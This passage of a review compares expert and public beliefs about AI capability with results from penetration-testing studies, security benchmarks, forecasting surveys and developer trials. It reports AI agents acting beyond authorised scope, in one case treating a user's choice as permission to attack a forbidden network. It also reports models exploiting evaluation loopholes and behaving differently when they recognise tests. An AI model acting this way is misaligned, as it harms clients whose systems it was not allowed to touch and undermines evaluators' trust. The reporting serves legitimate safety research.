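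DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is also not a frontier model. Yu and colleagues chose it partly because it would help with authorised attacks without often refusing. Each assisted participant's use of it cost roughly $7.50, about 5% of their pay, while a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168. AISI's models also effectively started inside that network, past the kind of barrier that stopped DeepSeek's model. The two results therefore don't contradict each other, and the experiment can't show whether a stronger model would still need a person to get in.

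The extra findings made more work for the people checking them. Experts rejected roughly 105 of the assisted group's 411 candidate findings (25.5%) and 27 of the unaided group's 139 (about 19%). Some errors could have misled a client. One report described a suspected password-reset flaw as an account takeover, which nobody had demonstrated, and another named the wrong machine as the source of leaked credentials.

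### Staying in scope

Four people accounted for 87% of the assisted group's 505 out-of-scope actions. Leaving out those four and their partners, 11 of the remaining 16 assisted people still went out of scope at least once, compared with 2 of 16 unaided people. An agent can issue commands much faster than people type, which gives it more chances to go out of scope, so the assisted group's total being 63 times as high doesn't show that the model was 63 times as careless as a person. The total would still matter to a company whose systems the tester had no right to touch.

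Supervision sometimes made things worse. In one session, the model suggested attacking a forbidden network as a next step. The participant selected that option, and the model treated the choice as permission. It continued even after noticing that the network was not on the original list. In another session, the model refused to test forbidden networks but later tested some.

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the security company Dreadnode, measured this weakness in eight models. Each of its 30 tasks has a flag that a model can get only by breaking a rule. In one task, the model logs in to a help desk as an ordinary analyst and has to check whether that account can read a restricted ticket. The account can read it only if the model first reassigns the ticket to itself, which the client has forbidden. A careful tester would stop there and report that the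 ticket was protected.

The researchers ran each task with and without the rule. Claude Opus 4.8 got the flag in 81% of attempts without the rule and stayed in scope in 70% of attempts with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 71% and 34%. Two models with fairly similar hacking skills can differ greatly in how often they stay in scope. A weak model can also look restrained because it rarely gets far enough to go out of scope. Trinity Large Thinking stayed in scope most often, at 87%, but got the flag in only 12% of attempts without the rule.

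A test that checked only whether the model submitted the flag would have missed most of the 558 violations that Caldwell and colleagues counted, because in 331 of them the model did not submit it. In 46 of those 331, the model had obtained the flag by a forbidden action. Another model identified the 331 by reading the logs, and a human check found that it was too strict but missed no violations. The tasks offered no permitted way to reach the goal, so the models would probably stray less often on a job where one existed. Writing the rule in formal contract language made no consistent difference. Yu and colleagues suggest enforcing the scope with network controls, which do not depend on the model obeying or a supervisor paying attention.

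### Agents and professionals on a live network

The networks in both of these studies existed only for research. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) used the real computer science networks of a large research university, with about 8,000 machines. The study, led from Stanford and published in December, compared ten professionals with six existing agents and with ARTEMIS, the researchers' own scaffold. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model sends out other agents to work in parallel, and a separate module checks their findings before submitting them.

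The researchers scored up to ten hours of work by the severity and technical difficulty of the weaknesses found. The table ranks the ten people together with the agents that found at least one weakness.

| Scaffold | Model | Place out of 15 | Valid submissions | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | Claude Sonnet 4, with several models as supervisors | 2nd | 82% | $59 |
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 7th | 55% | $18 |
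| Codex | GPT-5 | 11th | 57% | – |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 14th | 57% | – |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 15th | 80% | – |

The agent that came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, cost about as much as a professional, whose time Lin and colleagues put at $60 an hour. A different agent cost $18 an hour and beat five of the ten professionals. Nearly half of that agent's submissions were invalid, while eight of the ten professionals submitted nothing invalid.

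ARTEMIS made some mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. It reported that it had logged in with default passwords because the server had returned "200 OK", the standard code for a successful request, but the server had sent it back to the login page. ARTEMIS also had trouble with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten people found a way to run commands on a Windows machine through a remote-control page, while ARTEMIS reported minor problems with the page and moved on. But working through text commands could also help. People gave up on an old server because their browsers would not load its page, and ARTEMIS got in by setting a command-line tool to ignore the security warning.

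The researchers later gave ARTEMIS hints of varying detail about four weaknesses that people had found and it had missed. With these hints, it found each of them at least once. Its main difficulty was apparently identifying what was worth pursuing, which a puzzle's designers have usually done for the player.

The choice of scaffold mattered much more on the university network than on puzzles. On Cybench, a widely used set of capture-the-flag puzzles, GPT-5 solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent. On the university network, it scored 53.2 points with ARTEMIS and 19.4 with CyAgent.

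The study was still easier than a real attack because the university's IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The study was also shorter than most penetration tests, which last one to two weeks. Ten people are too few for firm conclusions about the ranking. No agent went out of scope, but somebody watched every session and could stop it at any time.

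Agents have improved a lot since then. Lin and colleagues left out PentestGPT, an older tool, because it needed a person's help. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) tests both that version, whose operator had to describe the screen to the model, and a newer one that runs by itself on Claude Opus 4.8. Agents may also be raising fewer false alarms. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) reports that its system of more than 100 agents found all 21 flaws planted in a piece of test software and raised no false alarms. However, Microsoft was testing its own system, and looking for flaws in one program is different from exploring a live network. Today's best agents would probably do better at the university than ARTEMIS, which came second, but its error rate is a poor guide to theirs.

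### Tests of defensive work

Defenders investigate the evidence an attacker leaves behind. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tests models on this kind of investigation. The researchers, most of whom work at Microsoft, simulated eight known attacks on a fictional company and stored its logs in 57 tables. A model gets an alert and one of 589 questions about the attacks, then searches the tables for the answer.

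A right answer earns 1 point. A wrong answer can earn partial credit if it includes something from an earlier step of the investigation. The last step before the answer earns 0.4, the one before that earns 0.4² = 0.16, and so on. A model that averages 0.6 therefore answered at most 60% of the questions correctly. The best average in the first published results was 0.368. GPT-5.1 has since scored 0.582, and Claude Opus 4.5 has scored 0.606.

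SentinelLABS's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* cites the 0.368 figure as evidence that models struggle with realistic investigations. SentinelLABS belongs to SentinelOne, which sells security software and so has a commercial interest in how customers judge such tools. Its main objection is that ExCyTIn-Bench supplies the right questions, while a security operations team has to decide which alerts to investigate, which data to fetch and when to call for help. That objection doesn't depend on the 0.368 figure, which is out of date. SentinelLABS reviewed four benchmarks and found that none measured how long it takes to detect or contain an attack. It also objects that all four use language models to write questions or grade answers, often models from the company whose products are being tested.

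Models did poorly on a later benchmark that gave them no question to answer. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gave five models between 75,000 and 135,000 raw log records at a time and told them to flag every malicious event. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, flagged 3.8% of the malicious events on average. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the events for every type of attacker goal, and none did.

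The 3.8% and the 0.606 are on different scales, and the newer test may also be stricter than real security work. An attack can leave many records, and an analyst who finds a few may already know enough to raise the alarm. But Opus 4.6 is newer than the model that scored 0.606, so its low score supports the claim that framing the question is a large part of the work. The models tested date from April 2026 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

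### A quiz that models won

Multiple-choice questions resemble real security work even less. RSAC's *Human Experts Can’t Beat Most LLMs at a Cybersecurity Knowledge Competition* describes a quiz at the company's 2025 security conference, in which 279 attendees competed against 39 models. The models did better in all 21 topics. People got nearly 33% of their answers wrong. Only three models did worse, two of them tiny and the third from the first generation of Meta's Llama models.

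If the quiz measured ability to do the job, 36 models would have been better at security work than the people who do it. Yet in the same year, Forescout found that more than half of the 50 models it tried failed basic vulnerability-finding tasks. The attendees were volunteers and may not represent the profession, but a better sample would not remove the contradiction.

The format explains much of the difference. Players only had to recognise the right answer among four, and RSAC notes that models do substantially worse when the same questions have no options. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, similarly found that models of that period succeeded on about 70% of knowledge questions, but on only 20–40% of tasks in contests where they had to attack opponents while protecting their own systems. RSAC sensibly concludes that experienced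 professionals can use a model to recall things they once knew.

### Why a score can be too high or too low

Evaluators can overstate a model's ability if it has seen the answers. Players publish solutions to old puzzles, and developers may train models on these solutions. Include Security thinks that many of the easier puzzles are small variations on published ones. Some researchers use only flaws that became public after a model's training ended, but Happe and Cito warn that details can circulate before the announcement. They suggest changing names and passwords in each copy of a test, which stops a model from succeeding by repeating a memorised string. Yu and colleagues checked for leaks by asking DeepSeek's model six questions about hidden details of their network, and it answered none correctly.

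A planted route can also make a score too high, because it guarantees a way in that the designers thought was passable. Models can find unintended shortcuts as well. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now exploit loopholes in evaluations and distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to. Caldwell and colleagues point out that a model that recognises a test might behave more cautiously than it would with a real client, or might treat the exercise as a game in which the rules don't matter.

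Test scores understate a model's ability when testers do too little to draw it out. In the papers Happe and Cito reviewed, some researchers stopped a model after 15 steps or ten minutes. By comparison, the assisted participants in the experiment by Yu and colleagues used a median of 469 million tokens each, nearly five times AISI's limit for a run on The Last Ones. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues found that a good match between model and scaffold could change results by a factor of up to 2.6.

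Refusals can reduce a score to zero. In the Stanford study, Claude Code and another agent, MAPTA, refused the task and found nothing. ARTEMIS ran on the same models and never refused. The zeros therefore show little about what the models could do, although they accurately reflect what a tester would get from using either product unmodified.

A single run can also understate an agent's value. Suppose a system has ten flaws and two agents each find four of them per run. One always finds the same four, while the other finds a random four. After three runs, the first agent has still found only four, but the second has found 10 × (1 − 0.6³), or about eight on average. Conde and colleagues therefore recommend combining findings from repeated runs, because clients often test the same system many times.

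These errors don't reliably cancel out. A test can use an old puzzle that the model has memorised and also stop the model too early, and readers can't tell from the score alone which error was larger.

### Which doubts hold up

Professionals' best-supported concern is that models need something to keep them in scope. Both the experiment with human testers and ScopeBench support this, and even the best model in ScopeBench strayed in a substantial share of attempts. Many professionals also assume that a human supervisor will solve the problem, but the experiment with human testers is strong evidence against that. The invalid findings in both human comparisons also support professionals' doubts about models' judgement, though the Stanford figures come from older models.

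The belief that models can only assist looks much weaker. The best agent in the Stanford study, built on 2025 models, outscored nine of the ten professionals, though the other agents did no better than half of the professionals. In the other experiment, a cheap model working alone outscored the average tester who had the same model to help. It is still reasonable to believe that a model of that class may need a person to choose a promising direction and get deeper into a network. Nobody has run the same comparison with a frontier model.

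ARTEMIS found nine valid weaknesses on a real network, so the claim that "models solve puzzles, not real networks" is wrong if taken literally. It is still right as a warning about test scores, because puzzle results did not predict which scaffold would do well at the university, and quiz results were an even worse guide to real security work.

A model that can work on an attack for many hours may still lose track of what it has found or what is off limits, but the evidence is mixed. ARTEMIS could work for 16 hours by saving summaries and starting fresh sessions. In the other experiment, though, some participants had to point out findings that their model had left out of its reports, and one model broke limits that it had kept to earlier.

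The results from spring 2026 give security operations staff good reason to doubt that a model can find an attack in raw logs without guidance. There is less reason to doubt that a model can help when staff know what to ask, because scores on guided investigations rose by well over half between the first ExCyTIn-Bench results and the later ones. None of these studies tests whether a model could recognise a kind of attack that nobody had described before.

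## Forecasts and self-assessments checked against results

Forecasting studies collect predictions of a number or a date, which can be checked against later results, unlike the answers in the surveys of security professionals. A trial with software developers also compared the time they thought AI had saved them with the time their work actually took.

A forecast depends on both *b*, the ability a person believes a model has, and how fast the person expects models to improve. Someone whose forecast for next year is too low may have underestimated today's models, their rate of improvement, or both.

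### Benchmark scores in 2025

The AI Digest asked people to forecast the best scores models would reach on five benchmarks by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the 421 participants' median forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Capture-the-flag puzzles | 35% | 62% | 82% |
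| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in real Python projects | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems (a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath and RE-Bench, and the largest error was on Cybench. Forecasters expected the best model to fail 38% of the Cybench puzzles, and it failed 18%.

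Epoch AI suggests two reasons for this error, based on the few dozen participants who explained their forecasts. Some just remarked that the benchmark seemed hard, without extending the existing trend in scores. Others expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny.

Only the first of these is a mistake about what models can do. The question was about the best reported score, so a participant who expected companies not to report their best results could have judged the models correctly and still answered 62%. The 20-point error therefore probably overstates how much participants underestimated the models' hacking ability.

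Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI. But the AI Digest recruited them through its newsletter and posts on X, without seeking security expertise, so their answers don't show what penetration testers would have forecast.

The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was seven points above the actual score of 81%. Participants argued that companies train their models to do well on this benchmark and that scores tend to rise quickly once they start to climb. Epoch AI finds these arguments broadly sound and is not sure why the score stopped there. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, about a third of participants answered before they could take into account OpenAI's o3 model, which raised the best score to 71.7%.

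The AI Futures Project's own staff, who had written a well-known scenario of very fast AI progress, forecast Cybench scores especially accurately. Two of them did worst on RE-Bench and one on SWE-bench Verified, in each case because their forecasts were too high. Expecting fast progress seems to have helped on Cybench, where scores rose faster than most people expected, and hurt elsewhere. Across the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

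The survey also covered OpenAI's risk ratings for its models. The median participant gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium during 2025, and it did. The median chance given for the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear rating rising from medium to high was only 30%, but it rose too. Many participants doubted that models could help experts develop truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But the rating could also rise if models gave meaningful help to people with only basic training, which participants had not expected. Because OpenAI is judging its own products, the ratings are weaker evidence than a test score.

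The AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated the survey for 2026 and stopped accepting forecasts on January 25. The questions again cover benchmark scores and company revenues, and nobody can fully score the forecasts until the year ends.

### A panel of AI experts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It compares AI experts' forecasts with those of the public and of superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

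In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that this set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five of them. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The experts' 14% corresponds to about two problems, so what looks like a five-year error in the forecast is a difference of three problems.

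The panel's forecast of time horizons is better evidence because METR estimates time horizons from many tasks. In April and May 2026, panellists forecast the longest time horizon, at 80% success, that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

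The experts' forecast implies slower growth than the recent trend. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes log₂(3.4/1.5), or about 1.2, doublings. With 8.4 months left in the year, that is one doubling every seven months. METR's earlier results implied a doubling time of 4.2 months, which would have given a forecast of 1.5 × 2^(8.4/4.2), or 6 hours. Extending the trend would also have given a higher forecast on Cybench.

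When researchers check forecasts like these two early, the errors they find will nearly always be underestimates, because the best score on a benchmark can rise but not fall. They can learn in May that a forecast for December was too low, but they can't learn that it was too high until December. The 2025 survey is a fairer test because its forecasts ran for the full period, and its errors went both ways.

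The panel also answered a cybersecurity question about money lost to crime. People reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI for 2025. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's forecast for 2026 as $25 billion if AI progress is slow through 2030 and $31 billion if it is rapid. There is no result to compare with these forecasts yet, and when there is, it will be a poor measure of what models can do. Many panellists expected deepfakes and personalised scams to cause much of the increase, so losses could rise steeply even if models never broke into a network.

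### Biology and the 2022 tournament

Biologists made a larger error about a test in their own field. In the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 top forecasters estimated when a model would outscore the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test covers problems that come up in virology experiments. Most participants expected this to happen only after 2030. Within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 already matched a group of top virologists.

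The experts were well qualified to judge the difficulty of the questions. The institute's summary memo, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, says that 27 of the 46 had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. But knowing how hard a question is for a virologist may not help much in judging how hard it is for a model, as Dreyfuss and Raux found with school mathematics. The memo dates the o3 result to April 2025.

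The error also affected the experts' estimates of danger. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% in 2028. The median estimate was 1.5% if a test in early 2026 showed that AI matched the best team of virologists.

Together, the two figures show how unlikely the experts must have thought this result was. Let *p* be the probability that a forecaster gives to AI matching the team by early 2026, and *r* the risk if it doesn't. For the forecaster's answers to be consistent,

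0.3% = *p* × 1.5% + (1 − *p*) × *r*

Since *r* cannot be negative, *p* is at most 0.3/1.5, or 20%. The two figures are medians, so they may not describe any one expert. But someone who gave both answers and then learned about o3 should have raised their estimate of the risk about fivefold or changed their mind about what the test shows.

It could be reasonable for them to change their minds about the test, because answering questions about experiments is different from doing them, and performance on the test may transfer poorly to laboratory work. The institute asked separately what would happen if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus, and the o3 result doesn't show that AI can do this.

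The institute has also scored part of its 2022 tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute highlights four results on AI benchmarks, each of which the participants had thought unlikely.

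| Result | Probability from experts in the field | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

An event can happen despite a low forecast without proving the forecast wrong. The four results were also not independent, because better models would raise all four scores together, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. If they had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 500 by the experts' forecasts and 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'.

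The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so general pessimism about technology does not explain the low figures. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Across all 38 questions, the typical participant was less accurate than a formula that extended the current trend.

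Participants' accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks, including those from AI.

### Forecasters on forecasting

In the panel's February 2026 results, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters by 2028 on ForecastBench, a benchmark for predicting real events. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the institute's short summary gave a very different impression from its full report. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the question.

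In July the institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). Four months later, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equalled or beat the best human forecasters on traditional forecasting questions. AI may still not beat skilled forecasters on ForecastBench until 2028, but that date looks late.

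De Neufville is a forecaster and works with a company that builds AI forecasting agents. A year earlier, he had written that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He still thinks this was probably true then, but he now considers AI agents close to human performance.

### Developers' estimates of their own speed

People can overestimate how much AI helps them. In a trial from February to June 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks from their own projects, then randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each one. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. According to METR's later survey report, the developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average, so they thought it had made them about 20% faster.

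The trial tested older tools than those in use today. During 2025 many developers began using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and METR believes AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier. It tried to measure the change in a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The original developers took 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

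METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI can finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part.

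An invented example shows how holding tasks back distorts the result. A developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour on each of eight tasks and nine hours on each of the other two, a total of 26 hours out of 100. If the developer submits only the first eight, the experiment will show a saving of 10% instead of 26%.

One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks the figures probably understate the true gain, but cannot say by how much.

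METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said that AI let them do tasks three times as fast. METR also asked how much more valuable AI made their work, and the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. A researcher might use AI to build a data display in an hour instead of a day, but if they wouldn't have built it without AI, the gain in value may be much smaller than the gain in speed.

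Respondents estimated that AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the trial that found developers were slower with it. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the survey asked different people about value and the trial measured time. But METR has other reasons to think the answers may be too high. Seven respondents gave a multiple of ten or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could check public work by two of them, and it is confident that both overstated the gain. METR's own employees gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

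The sample also probably over-represents people who favour AI. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and half of all respondents regularly used Claude Code. People with no interest in AI had little reason to answer a long survey about it, although METR paid most respondents.

The 2025 trial is still relevant to these estimates because even with better tools, someone who finishes a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it, so they have to guess. The guess may have become harder now that people run several agents at once and take on work they would not have done before. But the trial does not justify subtracting 40 points from a 2026 estimate, because that figure comes from 16 developers using early-2025 tools. A developer who wrongly believed then that AI was saving time may well be correct today.

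### Physicians' ratings

Physicians' opinions of models have agreed fairly well with a benchmark. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), Xu, Wu and colleagues tested six general-purpose models on nine clinical cases. Each model questioned a simulated patient, ordered tests, and gave a diagnosis and a treatment plan. A senior specialist, a junior specialist, and a physician from another specialty did the same for each case.

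Another 37 physicians then ranked the nine analyses of each case and scored them on seven qualities, such as accuracy and the logic of the questions, though not every physician judged every case. The researchers combined the seven scores into one measure of how capable each model seemed, giving more weight to the qualities that best predicted the rankings. They compared this measure with how often each model's first choice of diagnosis was correct on DiagnosisArena, a benchmark of real cases.

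Models with higher benchmark scores generally got higher ratings. A straight line accounts for 90% of the variation in ratings (R² = 0.90, a correlation of about 0.95). A smoothed curve accounts for 97%, but a flexible curve will fit almost any six points well. The curve flattens towards the top, so the physicians seem to have given the best models less credit for additional accuracy.

To find out where the ratings and the benchmark differed, Xu and colleagues shuffled the models' scores on one quality at a time, 10,000 times each. If shuffling a quality often moved the physicians' ranking closer to the benchmark's, that quality probably counts for little in the benchmark. The rankings moved closer in 8,065 shuffles for whether the analysis would be acceptable in practice, 7,143 for the logic of the questions, 3,858 for the completeness of the treatment plan and only 147 for the accuracy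 of the diagnosis.

The physicians' comments show why practical acceptability mattered to them. One said a model had recommended a large volume of fluid for a patient with kidney injury after heart failure, which the patient's heart could not have handled. Another complained that a model had diagnosed tuberculosis without asking for the relevant tests. A benchmark that checks only the diagnosis would give the tuberculosis answer full marks if the diagnosis was correct.

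The high correlation may not hold in a hospital. The physicians saw reference answers next to each analysis, so they could easily tell when a diagnosis was wrong. A physician using a model on a real patient has no such answers. The correlation also doesn't show whether physicians generally rate models too high or too low, because someone who overestimated every model by the same amount would still put them in the right order. The ratings and the benchmark use different scales, so a belief gap can't be calculated from them.

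The rankings give some evidence that physicians can recognise good work by a model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 ranked slightly above the senior specialists on average, and almost all of the models ranked above physicians from other specialties.

### How people can underestimate models and overestimate their benefits

In these studies, people tended to underestimate the ability of the best models and overestimate the benefit to themselves. They can make both errors at once because ability and benefit are different quantities. When a model does much better in a test than at work, a person's estimate can easily fall between the two. For example, if a model succeeds in 80% of attempts in a test and 40% at work, a professional who believes it succeeds in 60% underestimates its test performance by 20 points and overestimates its performance at work by the same amount.

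Even someone who knows how often a model succeeds can misjudge how much time it saves. Suppose a task takes a developer an hour by hand. With AI, the developer spends 10 minutes writing instructions, 5 minutes waiting, 40 minutes checking the result and 15 minutes fixing it. That adds up to 70 minutes, 10 more than doing the task by hand. A developer who remembers the short wait better than the long check will overestimate the benefit. The same developer may underestimate what the model can do, having never given it a task that would take a day by hand.

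Of the two tendencies, underestimating ability has the stronger evidence. It appears in several studies, in different fields and years, and among people with very different views of AI. Even AISI, whose job is to test models, was struck by how they broke into Zero Energy. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared various groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts' forecasts were closer but still too low, as were Todd's own.

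The evidence that people overestimate how much language models help them comes mainly from one trial with 16 developers, supported by METR's doubts about its own survey. None of these studies measured both errors in the same people. Researchers could do so by asking developers to forecast a benchmark score and their own time savings, then measuring both.

Several forecasts, however, overestimated progress. The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. Todd found that AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario also assumed faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised that estimate to about 75%.

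The same forecasters, who had been too optimistic about one measure of progress, were then too pessimistic about another. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, called this acceleration "very unexpected" and calculated that it was five months ahead of their scenario.

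Company revenue also complicates the claim that people overestimate AI's benefits. The median participant in the 2025 survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave participants an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. Customers valued AI more than these enthusiasts had expected, though some may have paid because they overestimated the benefit, as the developers in METR's trial did.

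Some predictions are too vague to be scored as right or wrong. *hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews a list of predictions. One was that AI systems would solve the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, which they did in July. Another, that they would write a publishable mathematics paper from scratch, was ambiguous. Agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, but people disagreed about whether they could also have written the papers.

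The table gives the direction and size of the error wherever there is a result to compare with.

| Belief | Who held it | Answer | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Cybench score in 2025 | 421 forecasters | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| Best OSWorld score in 2025 | Same | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points too low |
| Best SWE-bench Verified score in 2025 | Same | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
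| Best FrontierMath score in 2025 | Same | 40% | 40.7% | Under 1 point too low |
| Revenue of three AI companies at the end of 2025 | Same | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low by a factor of 1.9 |
| When AI would match top virologists on a test | 46 experts and 22 top forecasters | Mostly after 2030 | April 2025 | More than five years too late |
| Four AI benchmark results in the 2022 tournament | Experts in the field | 24.6% likely on average | All four happened | Too low |
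| The same four results | Superforecasters | 9.7% likely on average | All four happened | Too low, by more than the experts |
| Best score on hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems in 2026 | AI experts | 14% | At least 33% | At least 19 points too low, on 15 problems |
| Task length at 80% success by the end of 2026 | AI experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 8 | Probably too low |
| Pace of progress in the *AI 2027* scenario | Its authors | 100% | About 65%, later revised to 75% | Too fast by a third to a half |
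| AI's effect on own working time, early 2025 | 16 developers | About 20% faster | 19% slower | Benefit about 40 points too high |

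## How beliefs and test results enter deployment decisions

A security team's wrong beliefs about models do harm mainly through two decisions: how far to rely on a model in its own work, and how strong an AI-assisted attacker to prepare for. These decisions need different numbers, because a success rate far too low for the team to use a model unchecked can still mean that an attacker using it would probably get in.

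### When to check a model's work

Suppose that a model's output is right with probability *p*, that an error nobody catches costs *L*, and that a check that would catch it costs *c*. Without the check, the average loss per output is (1 − *p*)*L*. Skipping the check therefore pays only if

(1 − *p*)*L* < *c*, or *p* > 1 − *c*/*L*

If an uncaught error costs $50,000 and a check costs $500, skipping the check saves money only if the model is right more than 99% of the time. At 95%, the average loss from an unchecked output is $2,500, five times the cost of the check. A tester can therefore believe that a model is right 95% of the time and still have good reason to check everything it writes. Many of the penetration testers Yu and colleagues surveyed may be in this position.

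The costs in the table are invented.

| Cost of an uncaught error | Cost of a check | Skip the check if the model is right more than |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $500 | 50% of the time |
| $50,000 | $500 | 99% |
| $50,000 | $50 | 99.9% |
| $1,000,000 | $500 | 99.95% |

The less time or money a check takes, the more accurate a model must be to justify skipping it. People therefore have more reason to keep checking a tool's work if it supplies a proof that somebody can rerun in a minute. The required accuracy is lower when checks miss some errors. If errors cost $50,000 each and a $500 check catches only half of them, skipping the check saves money once the model is right more than 98% of the time.

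The *p* in this calculation is the model's accuracy on the team's own work, not its test score. Suppose a model is right 99.5% of the time in a test but only 97.5% on clients' systems. This two-point transfer gap would hardly matter to someone deciding whether to try the model, but it reverses the decision about the $500 check.

The formula covers only what the model reports. If the model misses a flaw, there is no output to check, and someone has to test the system again to find it. Let *q* be the chance that the model missed a serious flaw that a person would find. A second test by a person is worth buying if *qL* is greater than its cost. Suppose *q* is 10% and a human test costs $20,000. The test is worth buying for a payment system where a break-in would cost $500,000, because the average loss without it is $50,000, but not for an internal tool where a break-in would cost $50,000, because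 the average loss is then $5,000. A company could therefore sensibly use the same AI tester alone on the internal tool and alongside people on the payment system.

### How strong an attacker to plan for

An attacker may need only one success. If a model breaks into a network in 30% of runs and the runs are independent, it has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7^10) of succeeding at least once in ten runs. Failed runs can also be cheap. Ten runs on The Last Ones with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which got only about a third of the way through on average, would cost less than one of the $500 checks above.

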